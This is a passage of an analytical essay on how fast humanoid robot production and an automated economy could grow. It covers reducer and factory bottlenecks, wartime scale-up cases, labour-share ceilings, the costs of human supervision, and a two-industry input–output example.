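Present humanoid robots cannot work a full factory shift. At a conference in Stuttgart in September 2026, Siemens's André Scholz said that humanoid prototypes run for two to four hours, while factories need them for shifts of eight to twelve hours. Humanoid Guide's *Field notes · Day one* (2026) also reports that motors overheat after two or three hours. If a $100,000 robot works four hours a day for three years, its hardware costs about $23 per hour of work, excluding repairs.

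This also explains why cheap humanoids have not led to a boom in factory automation. Unitree's R1 Air starts at 29,900 yuan (about $4,500), less than half of Todd's $10,000, but it is a small machine for education and entertainment. UBTECH's full-size humanoids, which customers buy for factory work, still bring in about $96,000 each. Siemens wants the cost of an industrial humanoid to fall from €250,000 to €30,000, which would take nine or ten doublings at Todd's learning rate and about 17 at a 12% rate.

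### Growth from a tiny base

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that rate, they would make about 75 million in 2031. The 2025 estimate is uncertain, since Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts the number at more than 20,000, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

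Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 vary even more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide counts, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. According to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), the research firm IDC puts the world total at nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier. At that rate, shipments would double about every five months.

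Counterpoint Research, the source of the 22,000 figure, found growth of nearly 300%, which is a doubling every six months. It expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, 210% more than in 2025, which would be a doubling about every seven months. The growth that Denain and Rivière measured up to 2025 has therefore continued, perhaps a little more slowly.

They still do not trust it as a forecast. Doubling is easier from a few thousand robots than from a few hundred thousand, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. 凤凰网科技's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026) reports Counterpoint figures in which entertainment, research, education and data collection account for more than 60% of humanoids, and manufacturing for 13%, or fewer than 3,000 robots in six months. Demand for research and publicity robots could disappear long before useful robots arrive.

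Output of more established robots grows more slowly. Output of four-legged robots, about 81,000 in 2025, doubles every ten months. Output of robot arms, about 570,000, takes eight years to double, even though arms do far more useful work than humanoids. Factories could make more arms if customers ordered them, so the growth rate of a mature product is a poor guide to how fast manufacturers could expand if demand suddenly jumped.

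### What happened in wartime

Wars have caused jumps of that kind. Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which a sudden need forced manufacturers to make more of a complex product, and compared how much output multiplied each year before and after the need arose. The last column of the table below converts the later rate into a doubling time. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

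| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
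| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to one doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, by the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 a year. A demand shock then raises growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. Three years at those rates gives about 9 to 34 million robots a year at the end of 2030, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

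The calculation assumes that a shock multiplies whatever growth came before it, which is hard to justify from six cases. American synthetic rubber had not been growing at all, and then grew faster than anything else in the table. Even with the government paying, it took four years to build up the industry from almost nothing. It may be safer to read the last column directly. The fastest wartime industries doubled every five or six months and kept growing rapidly for years while the demand lasted. Humanoids are now doubling at roughly the same rate, from a tiny base.

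Wartime governments could also order a carmaker to build tanks, whereas robot companies would have to outbid carmakers for plants and workers. But if robots could replace most manual labour, robot companies might have more money to do this than any wartime ministry had. Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the wartime comparison is too optimistic or too pessimistic. It also doesn't identify what would run short, so they then look at factories and parts.

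### Factories and gears

In Shanghai, Tesla went from breaking ground to building trial cars in eight months. That fits the minimum of six to nine months that Denain and Rivière give for China, though ten to twelve is more usual. Most of the difficulty lies inside the building, in installing and testing precision equipment and developing the production process. In the West a new factory takes two years or more, so converting an old one saves a lot of time. Ford converted its huge plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. This supports the part of Todd's argument about buildings.

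Getting enough parts is harder. The world already makes so many of most parts that robots would add little to demand. For example, a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories already make. But some parts are in short supply compared with what robots would need. For these, the table shows how many humanoids the world could build each year if the entire supply of the part went into them.

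| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gears for joints that carry weight, such as thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gears common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Compact gears for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | Measure the twisting force at a joint | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
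| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Drive the joints | 4,545,000 |

The supply of reducers is the first limit on humanoid production. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and the humanoid that Denain and Rivière use as a standard needs six planetary and four cycloidal. That is enough of each type for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output of 2025. If humanoid production keeps doubling every six months, it will reach that limit around the start of 2028. The practical limit is lower because makers of robot arms and machine tools also need reducers.

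The limit also depends heavily on the robot's design. The standard humanoid has simple hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand (an actuator is the motor, gears and electronics that move a joint). If most companies copied that, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and the limit would fall to about 170,000. Simple grippers could avoid this, and they may be good enough for warehouse work and light manufacturing.

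The true limit could also be higher than these figures. Unitree makes its own reducers and joint modules, and its founder said in October that it produces hundreds of thousands of joint motors and modules a year, according to 胡. Estimates of specialist gear companies' sales could easily miss this in-house production.

Nothing inherent to reducers prevents much higher production. They need accuracy to within micrometres, while computer chips need nanometres, and reducer factories don't need clean rooms. Current expansion plans would double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible under a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

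They apply these limits together to a demand shock at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of parts, leaving about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. The last column here gives the doubling time each result implies, starting from 200,000 robots a year.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Doubling time |
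|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 9–12 months |
| 5–10 million | Plausible | 6–8 months |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Less than 6 months |

The first row is cautious. If production kept doubling every nine months after 2027, the rate they assume before the shock, it would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030. So the "clearly achievable" range includes the possibility that a huge rise in demand doesn't speed up growth at all, because factories and gears arrive late. The second row is closer to how production of American tanks and fighter planes grew.

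### Why Todd's figure is so much higher

Todd allows five years, while Denain and Rivière allow three. If Denain and Rivière's plausible range kept growing at the same pace for two more years, it would reach roughly 40 to 140 million humanoids a year. Todd's 840 million would still be 6 to 20 times as high.

Todd's estimate rests mostly on a comparison by weight, which implies that a factory could make about nine robots in place of each car. Denain and Rivière compare floor area instead. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, and they estimate 0.09 humanoids per square foot, so a robot needs about as much factory space as a car. On that basis, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Floor area is probably the better guide, because a robot is lighter than a car but has many more joints to fit and test.

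The 0.09 figure is still only a rough guide. It comes from RoboFab, a US plant where Agility Robotics wants to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume the plant will make 60% of that. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026) reports that Agility shipped only about 150 in 2025. The planned capacity of UBTECH's Liuzhou plant is similar, at 0.07 per square foot, but it could be several times higher if the plant ran day and night.

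Whatever the right number of robots per square foot, converting car plants would not supply the gears. A billion humanoids a year would need 2,000 times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world makes now. Reaching that in five years would take 11 doublings, or one every five and a half months. If reducer output grew 30-fold in three years, the top of Denain and Rivière's range, and continued at the same rate, after five years it would be enough for about 145 million humanoids a year. Designers might find ways to use fewer reducers, and a carmaker with an idle transmission plant might learn to make them, but Todd's estimate depends on something like this happening very quickly.

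If factories made a billion humanoid robots a year, even parts that look plentiful now could become scarce. The world makes about 2 billion kWh of batteries annually. A billion humanoids with 2 kWh batteries, enough for nearly seven hours at the power consumption Todd gives for Optimus, would use the entire supply. Converting car factories to make robots would help, because batteries meant for electric cars could go into robots instead.

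Todd asked readers for more information on how feasible conversion would be, and said an unexpected part might become the bottleneck. Evidence since then suggests that five years of all-out effort by people would raise output to tens of millions of humanoids a year, perhaps somewhat more than 100 million. That would still be one of the fastest expansions of any complex product in history.

### How little final assembly matters

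Robots that build robots could speed up the growth in robot output, but automating final assembly alone would add little, as in the earlier example with 100 hours of work per robot. Staffing estimates for a real expansion support the same conclusion.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, equivalent to about 20 very large Tesla plants. About 40,000 people could build the factories. Running them would take another 40,000 if they needed as few workers as battery plants do, and up to 120,000 if they were more like car plants. Most of the jobs would not need advanced skills, so companies could train people while the factories were being built.

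Many companies employ more than 120,000 people, so a shortage of assembly workers would not hold back production. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, the estimate works out to 8 to 24 hours of work per robot. At $10 an hour, that labor costs $80 to $240, or at most 2.4% of the cost of a robot, which might be $10,000.

In the earlier example, the fleet of 1,000 robots doubled in about three and a half years. If replacing assembly workers with free robot labour cut the cost of a robot and its plant (c in the growth equation) by 2.4%, the doubling time would fall by only about six weeks. Halving the cost of actuators would shorten it far more. Actuators make up 62% of a humanoid's unit cost in a Siemens breakdown reported by Humanoid Guide, so halving their cost would make the robot 31% cheaper. If c also fell by 31%, the fleet would double in about two years.

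The staffing figures could be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet. If every plant needed as many workers per square foot, making 10 million robots would take nearly 800,000 workers, or about 157 hours of work per robot. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer workers per square foot. If they are wrong, automating assembly could save about 16% of the cost of a $10,000 robot, still much less than could be saved on actuators.

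Full automation also would not remove what limits output during the first few years, because a plant with no workers still needs reducers and takes time to build. People on a night shift could keep an assembly line running all night, just as robots could.

Unitree's accounts show that other companies do much of the work of making its robots. In the first nine months of 2025, Unitree made nearly 25,000 robots of all kinds in rented buildings, using machinery that had originally cost 10.3 million yuan (about $1.5 million). Over the same period it spent 520 million yuan on materials and parts. Nearly half of that went on mechanical parts, such as machined and die-cast pieces, and only 1% on basic materials such as steel and copper. It also paid other companies to wind some of its motors, mould plastic and cut metal. Suppliers own most of the machines needed to make Unitree's robots, so they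 would have to expand too for Unitree to double its output.

### Where robot workers would speed things up

Denain and Rivière say that besides assembling other robots, capable humanoids could help build factories faster, make more of the components, and generate training data that improves later robots. These contributions would matter only after the first few waves of production, once many capable robots were already at work.

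Components are probably the most valuable of these, because the supply of reducers limits robot output. But a gear plant that already runs its machines day and night gains little from robots that load them. It needs more grinding machines, so robots would also have to work in the factories that make those machines and the foundries that cast their frames.

Humanoid robots would help construction mainly by saving time. Todd suggests that the first ones could build more factories around the clock. That might take a few months off a Chinese project and perhaps a year off a Western one, though concrete would still have to harden and engineers would still have to test the equipment. Western projects also wait for permits, which extra workers would not speed up.

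*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* models the whole economy needed to make robots by replacing the human labour in today's production with equivalent robots and computers. In this model, an economy devoted to making more of these robots and computers consists mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. Most of the jobs it needs to automate are therefore heavy-industry trades, and it needs almost no waiters, doctors or teachers.

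This makes the task easier because robots could speed up their own production without being able to do every human job. But it also makes the task harder, because the work that would raise output most includes repairing furnaces, wiring new buildings and setting up grinding machines, which require far more skill than carrying boxes. Fitting screws on an assembly line is among the simpler jobs in the chain, and in 2026 people still do much of that work.

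## Growth when people must still do part of the work

Robots could become good enough to load machines, wire buildings and grind gears while a few jobs still need a person. The number of robots could then double every year, faster than the number of people could grow. How far output could grow depends mainly on how well extra robots can make up for a shortage of people, and on how quickly the remaining jobs that need a person disappear.

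### A ceiling at 20 times the starting output

Binder considers an economy in which people must still do one task in 20. Robots take over the other 19, and the workers who used to do them move to the remaining task. That task then gets 20 times as much human work as before, so output can grow 20-fold before labour runs out. In the earlier example, a million hours of human work a year was enough for 10,000 robots at 100 hours each. If robots take over 95 of those hours, each robot needs only five hours of human work, and the same million hours is enough for 200,000 robots.

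If output doubles every year, it grows 20-fold and reaches the ceiling after 4.3 years, then stays there unless robots take over more of the work. For output to keep doubling every year, the human share would have to halve every year, from one task in 20 to one in 40, then one in 80.

| Years of yearly doubling | Output | Largest possible human share | Human work per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100 hours |
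| 4.3 | 20 | 5% | 5 hours |
| 5.3 | 40 | 2.5% | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.003% | 11 seconds |

In the last row, everyone still works full time, but they spread their work over far more robots. The 11 seconds would have to cover everything people do for one robot, from mining the ore to repairing the finished machine.

Growth can continue at full speed until there are no spare workers left and then stop, so output would give little warning of the limit. Wages would be a better indicator, because once employers had nobody left to hire, pay would rise sharply in the jobs that people must still do.

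The one in 20 has to be a share of working time, which can be very different from a share of tasks. XPENG's claim to have automated 80% of its processes, for example, is based on a count of tasks. The ceiling also depends on which workers can move into the industries that make robots and their parts. If those industries employ a tenth of all workers, bringing in everyone else would raise their ceiling from 20-fold to 200-fold, enough for three more years of doubling. But a bank clerk cannot quickly learn to rebuild a furnace, so a shortage of particular skills could stop growth much earlier.

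Binder expects that people will probably have worked out how to automate the final tasks by the time the economy has grown 20-fold. If the economy doubled every year, they would have about four years to do it. They would have many more robots and computers to help them than engineers have now, but the remaining tasks would presumably be the ones that every earlier attempt had failed to automate.

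### When robots can make up for missing people

Fixed proportions are a harsh assumption. A factory that is short of repair workers could keep spare machines, or throw broken ones away, if robots made new machines cheaply enough. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how much this kind of substitution could add. If a fraction f of tasks stays human and robots can do practically unlimited amounts of everything else, output can rise by a factor of

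(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula applies only when σ is below 1, and σ = 0 means that tasks are combined in fixed proportions. The table applies the formula to three human shares.

| Share of tasks that stays human | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 5/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold | 3,200-fold |
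| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold | 128-fold |

With a 5% human share and an elasticity of one third, moving people to the remaining tasks still raises output 20-fold. The abundance of everything else multiplies output by about another 4.5, for a total increase of 89-fold. If output doubled every year, an 89-fold increase would take 6.5 years, compared with 4.3 years for a 20-fold increase.

The results depend heavily on the choice of elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States, which would point to the right-hand side of the table. But *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms also shift some tasks from people to machines, and estimates for capital and labour include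 this shift. Tasks are therefore probably harder to substitute for one another than those estimates suggest, so the columns further left may be the better guide.

The table also assumes that robots can do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that if AI added at most nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation.

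### Robots, a fixed amount of human work, and falling costs

At an elasticity of exactly 1, a fixed human workforce no longer sets a ceiling by itself. Economists often use the formula

output = R^a·H^(1−a)

where R is the number of robots, H is the amount of human work, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Adding 1% more robots raises output by about a%. Enough robots can raise output to any level, but each extra robot adds less than the one before. This is only an illustration, because nobody can measure a for an economy that does not exist yet.

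Robots also get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Suppose robots never wear out, their owners reinvest a constant share of output, and the cost of a robot with its plant falls in proportion to R^(−b), following the learning curve described earlier. The number of robots the owners can buy each year is then proportional to R^a × R^b, or R^(a+b).

Steady exponential growth requires purchases to double whenever the fleet doubles, which happens if a + b = 1. Each doubling takes longer than the last if the sum is below 1, and less time if it is above 1.

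At a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32, so a has to be 0.68 for each doubling of the fleet to take the same time. Doubling the fleet then raises output by 60% and makes robots 20% cheaper, so the owners can buy twice as many robots as before (1.6 divided by 0.8 is 2). Each doubling takes 13% longer than the one before it if a is only 0.5, and 8% less time if a is 0.8.

| Fall in cost per doubling | b | Value of a needed for steady growth |
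|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 12% (Unitree's prices) | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 15% (Unitree's costs, roughly) | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 20% (Todd) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.26 |

In a competitive economy, a is also the share of income that goes to robot owners. So at the learning rate of Unitree's prices, growth would slow down if people still earned more than 18% of income from their work.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive a similar condition for an economy in which machines do research as well as production. In their model, better technology takes the place of learning from experience. If the feedback is too weak, output grows only as a power of time, such as t² or t³, so its growth rate keeps falling. Erdil and Besiroglu also arrive at a threshold of 0.68, but from estimates of how quickly research becomes harder, and its match with the figure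 for a 20% learning rate is a coincidence.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Costs cannot fall forever if they include steel and concrete. If robots also wear out, the fleet reaches a maximum size once its owners spend their whole investment budget on replacing old ones.

The fleet of 1,000 robots from the first section yields $60 million a year. In this example, a fixed human workforce runs the fleet, the owners reinvest half the output, and 10% of the robots wear out each year. The cost per robot, including plant, falls from $100,000 to a floor of $50,000. If a is 0.5, the fleet stops growing at 36,000 robots, when output is six times as high, at $360 million a year. Half of that buys 3,600 robots a year, just enough to replace those that wear out.

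| Value of a | Robots at the ceiling | Output at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 times the start | 6 times the start |
| 0.68 | 270 times | 45 times |
| 0.8 | 7,800 times | 1,300 times |
| 0.9 | 60 million times | 10 million times |

At 0.9, the ceiling is so high that a shortage of land, energy or something else would surely stop growth first. At 0.5, the ceiling is lower than the 20-fold one in Binder's example. This number could plausibly be low enough for human work to limit growth in practice, or high enough that it would not.

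Without a cost floor, the fleet keeps growing because experience keeps making replacements cheaper, which leaves a little money for expansion. With a at 0.5 and a 20% learning rate, each doubling of the fleet would eventually take about 47% longer than the one before, so people living through the later doublings might find the slow growth hard to distinguish from a ceiling.

### Which jobs people keep

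A task that people must still do limits robot production only if making robots depends on that task. For example, a society that insists on human singers can still double its steel output.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, work out when robots can stop a fixed supply of workers from limiting an economy. The main requirement, which they call self-replication, is that producing one unit of robot work uses less than one unit of robot work, assuming that all other machinery is free and robots do every task in the robot factories. In one of their examples, a robot must do more than half as much work as a person to meet this requirement.

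If robots fail this test, robot factories still need people. As workers become scarcer and wages rise, robots also become more expensive, which weakens the incentive to automate other work. Labour then keeps a lasting share of national income.

Ray and Mookherjee's theorem shows that income per person can grow without limit if robots pass the test and some households are patient enough to keep investing. This holds even if some consumer goods, such as live music or handmade pottery, always require people, provided that robots and machinery do not. The theorem concerns the very long run and does not specify how many years the growth would take.

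Trammell and Korinek describe a case in between, where robots and machinery reproduce without human help but consumer goods still need some human work. If 1% more machines raises the output of consumer goods by only 0.5%, and the number of machines doubles every year, consumption doubles every two years. Anyone looking only at living standards would badly underestimate how fast industry was growing.

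In 2026, many of the hardest jobs to automate, such as fitting robot hands and repairing machine tools, are steps in making robots or their parts. The 5% of work that people must still do would limit growth much less if it were in restaurants.

### How quickly the human share could fall

Halving the human share of the work every year would be difficult to sustain, but several forces tend to reduce that share. The most basic is that wages rise as capital accumulates and labour stays scarce. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages can make expensive robots worth building even if robot technology never improves. New kinds of human work may appear, as they have in the past, but people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new jobs too.

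Steady automation can make growth speed up sharply. Suppose tasks must be done in fixed proportions and robots take over one percentage point of the original work each year. Output takes 50 years to double, because the human share must first fall to half. The next doubling takes 25 years. Near the end, cutting the human share from 2% to 1% doubles output in one year. Erdil and Besiroglu find the same pattern in a model that allows some substitution, which is one reason they doubt that slow automation would prevent very fast growth. But if people must always do the last 1%, output stops at 100 times its original level.

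Jones and Tonetti expect the acceleration to be slow. They call essential tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of a desktop computer, which now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, partly because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

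Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no further tasks had moved from people to machines after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at the same rate. Better machines for tasks that are already automated therefore add little unless machines also take on new tasks.

In their model, economic growth is only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues these historical patterns, but it explodes around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. Both projections depend on preliminary figures, including estimates of past automation that they obtained by querying ChatGPT.

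They also assume that new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would have strong incentives to aim research directly at the bottlenecks. This seems right for a robot boom, because if a shortage of furnace repairers were holding up the entire industry, a robot that could repair furnaces would earn its inventor a fortune. Companies had much weaker incentives to automate in the past, so the historical pace of automation probably understates how fast it would happen in a boom.

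#### Physical work

Bottlenecks might persist because physical work is harder to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds this into a growth model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement are often harder for machines than logic. In the model, output depends on thinking, which computers can do, and physical work, which still needs people. If each counts equally and computing power grows at 20% a year, the computers contribute only 10 percentage points to growth.

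In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of thinking. Computers take over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92.

The 92-year figure depends heavily on the 20% growth rate. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, the same increase in computing would take 22 years. But the example replaces only about half a million full-time workers, and replacing more would take longer. Computing power also may not be what robots mostly lack, since overheated motors and broken hands have held them back in 2026.

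#### Learning from human work

Another possible bottleneck is data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn each task from data that economic activity generates, so workers in effect train their own replacements. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls only as a power of time. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 1 and 2, then between years 2 and 4, then between years 4 and 8. Such a decline is far too slow to support yearly doublings.

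When the economy can reinvest its output in more capital, however, growth explodes at a finite date, even if tasks depend heavily on one another and extra data quickly becomes less useful. This happens because more machines do more work, which produces more data, which lets machines take on more tasks.

Data accumulates faster for some tasks than for others. A robot that loads a machine can record thousands of attempts in a week, while a steelworks may rebuild a furnace only once in several years. Farboodi and colleagues find that a few data-rich sectors can automate quickly while the rest of the economy lags behind. When tasks depend on one another, a planner would put more capital than the market does into tasks that lack data. People directing a robot boom could therefore speed it up by paying for data about rare jobs, perhaps by staging repairs for robots to practise on.

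### Samuel Hammond's case against explosive growth

Samuel Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that the world economy could grow by 30% a year for long. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he argues that models of explosive growth depend on a precise assumption, that doubling every input people can accumulate exactly doubles output. Growth then continues forever, but if output falls even slightly short of doubling, growth eventually fades.

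This objection is good against predictions of endless growth but weaker against predictions of a long boom. In the table of ceilings above, a value of 0.9 for a is clearly below the knife edge, yet output could still rise ten million-fold. Growth would eventually fade, but perhaps only after more than 20 doublings.

Hammond also points to Qatar, which can bring in an almost unlimited number of migrants, and blames their poor working conditions on how little each additional worker adds. Each additional robot could also add little if the number of factories stayed fixed, but robots can build factories too. Trammell and Korinek also compare robots with immigrants, and note that a larger workforce need not lower wages once the economy has built enough capital for everyone to use. The comparison with Qatar applies better to inputs that robots cannot make, including human work.

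Growth in one company or industry may also not produce growth in the whole economy. A pizzeria can keep reinvesting its profits until its customers get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and knowing how to make pizza more efficiently may not help much with hamburgers. A booming robot industry faces less of this problem at first, because it can keep making the same machines for its own use. The problem would grow as soon as people wanted the industry to produce something else.

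Hammond also thinks production would outstrip consumption if owners spent all their income on more capital, leaving the equivalent of China's ghost cities. Like the earlier objection about new cars, this objection matters little for the first few doublings. People may also prefer human service. Erdil and Besiroglu think customers would value 5% to 10% of present tasks only if a person did them, but consider it very unlikely that this alone would prevent growth of more than 30% a year. They also point out that industrial or military output could grow much faster than consumption.

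Finally, Hammond doubts that today's institutions could survive such rapid change, and compares it to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles per hour in four seconds. Binder replies to this kind of argument that regulation would slow the boom but probably not stop it. In an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and countries face the same competitive pressure.

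There is some historical support for this. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by restricting the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. As Erdil and Besiroglu recount, smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up. But a rule about factories at home should be easier to enforce than an export ban, because a large plant is harder to hide than a blueprint and a government can withhold its electricity.

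Hammond forecasts a series of S-curves, in which growth speeds up and then levels off as each new technology spreads. Binder's example, in which people still do one task in 20, would produce a similar curve. Output would rise 20-fold and then level off until engineers automated some of the remaining work, which would start another rise. Hammond and Binder differ most over how large each rise would be and how much time would pass between rises. Growth would be explosive if each rise took four years and the next began immediately, but with 30-year gaps, average growth would match Hammond's forecast.

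Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections, including regulation, slow automation and scarce resources, and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming AI can do nearly all human work. Several of the objections would succeed or fail together, because they depend on how easily the economy can substitute for tasks that people must still do.

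### Does supervision grow with the number of robots?

People might keep some work that robots could do because they want to control what the robots do. Erdil and Besiroglu treat required supervision and human decisions as tasks that nobody can automate. If AI remained so unreliable that a quarter of all tasks needed people, and the elasticity were one third, output could rise only eightfold. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 23% a year, below their threshold for explosive growth.

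A quarter may be far too high or too low, because different kinds of supervision grow for different reasons.

| Human work | What it grows with | Effect on growth if the rules stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Watching robots at work | Number of robots | A ceiling on the number of robots |
| Investigating accidents | Number of accidents | A ceiling, unless robots become safer |
| Inspecting new factories | Number of factories built each year | A maximum number of new factories a year |
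| Approving designs | Number of new designs | Little, if factories make many copies |
| Setting goals and reinvestment | Number of decisions | Little |

Supervising robots is the clearest case of a fixed share. If each supervisor looks after 20 robots in an eight-hour shift, each robot gets 24 minutes of attention, and a million supervisors can watch 20 million robots at a time. If the number of robots then doubled ten times while the number of supervisors stayed the same, each supervisor would be responsible for 20,480 robots and could give each one about 1.4 seconds per shift. People would then, in effect, be supervising the software that supervised the robots.

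Such rules can last long after they stop being technically necessary. London Underground trains still have drivers, although the technology to replace them partly or completely has existed for decades, according to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023). A rule that every train needs a driver fixes the ratio of drivers to trains. If robot factories had a similar rule, doubling the number of factories would require doubling the staff, however little the staff had to do.

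Employing even a few people costs more than their wages. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lists offices, lunches, payroll systems and driver's cabs in vehicles among the expenses that a company has only because it employs people. A mine with one human supervisor still needs some of these, as well as breathable air.

Inspection is easier to spread over many identical robots. To be fairly confident that fewer than one robot in 1,000 has a certain defect, an inspector needs to check about 3,000 robots at random and find the defect in none of them. The sample is the same size whether the factory has made 100,000 robots or 100 million, so people can check ordinary quality with almost no increase in work as output grows.

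Unless robots become safer as they multiply, the number of rare but serious accidents grows in proportion to the fleet, and so does the human work of investigating them. If the public will tolerate one fatal accident a year, a fleet of 10,000 robots could have no more than one for every 10,000 years of robot operation. A fleet of 10 million would have to be 1,000 times as safe. Demonstrating that would take about 30 million years of robot operation without a fatal accident, or three years of operation by the whole fleet.

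Approving new factories can limit growth in two ways. One is delay, which has the same effect as a longer construction time. In the earlier example, a six-month wait for approval would raise the doubling time from 1.4 years to about 1.8. Growth is slower but can remain exponential.

The other limit is the number of inspectors. If they can approve only 1,000 factories a year, the country can add no more than that, however many it already has. Growth is then linear, so doubling from 1,000 factories takes a year, but doubling from 100,000 takes a century. Standard designs would help, because inspectors could approve a design once and then visit only some of the sites.

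Deciding what to produce takes much less work per robot. The Gradient's essay argues that this is a social process and that people must take part even if machines do all the production. But deciding to double the number of solar panels takes no more meetings than deciding on the previous doubling. The work would increase if people wanted to choose among many more kinds of product, or if the neighbors of each new factory had to be persuaded to accept it.

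People therefore need not slow growth much if they only set goals and the rate of reinvestment, but requiring a person to watch every robot would eventually stop growth. As a compromise, governments could require human approval for new designs, dangerous sites and large changes in reinvestment, and let software handle routine checks. They would depend on that software to notice when something needs a person's attention.

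## How fast a fully automated economy could double

Once machines can do every job, a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Growth then depends on how quickly factories, mines and power plants can produce more factories, mines and power plants. Binder calculates this speed in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using official statistics on what American industries buy from one another and how much equipment they own.

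In Binder's calculation, AI and robots do all the work, but each industry still makes its products as it did in 2017. People may set the goals, but to find the maximum speed, Binder assumes that they reinvest everything the economy produces beyond what it uses up. Output then doubles in 1.2 years if plants run as they would in a wartime emergency, or in nine months if they run every hour of the week.

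### Two industries that supply each other

An economy that makes only machines and materials illustrates the method. Making one machine a year uses up 0.5 units of materials and requires a stock of 0.5 machines. Making one unit of materials a year uses up 0.2 units of materials (a steelworks needs steel) and requires a stock of one machine. Production uses up the materials, but the machines remain.

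Suppose this economy makes 1,000 machines a year.

| Industry | Yearly output | Materials used up each year | Machines in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Materials | 625 | 125 | 625 |
| Total | | 625 | 1,125 |

The machine-makers need 500 units of materials. The materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to produce 625 units, keeping 125 and selling the other 500.

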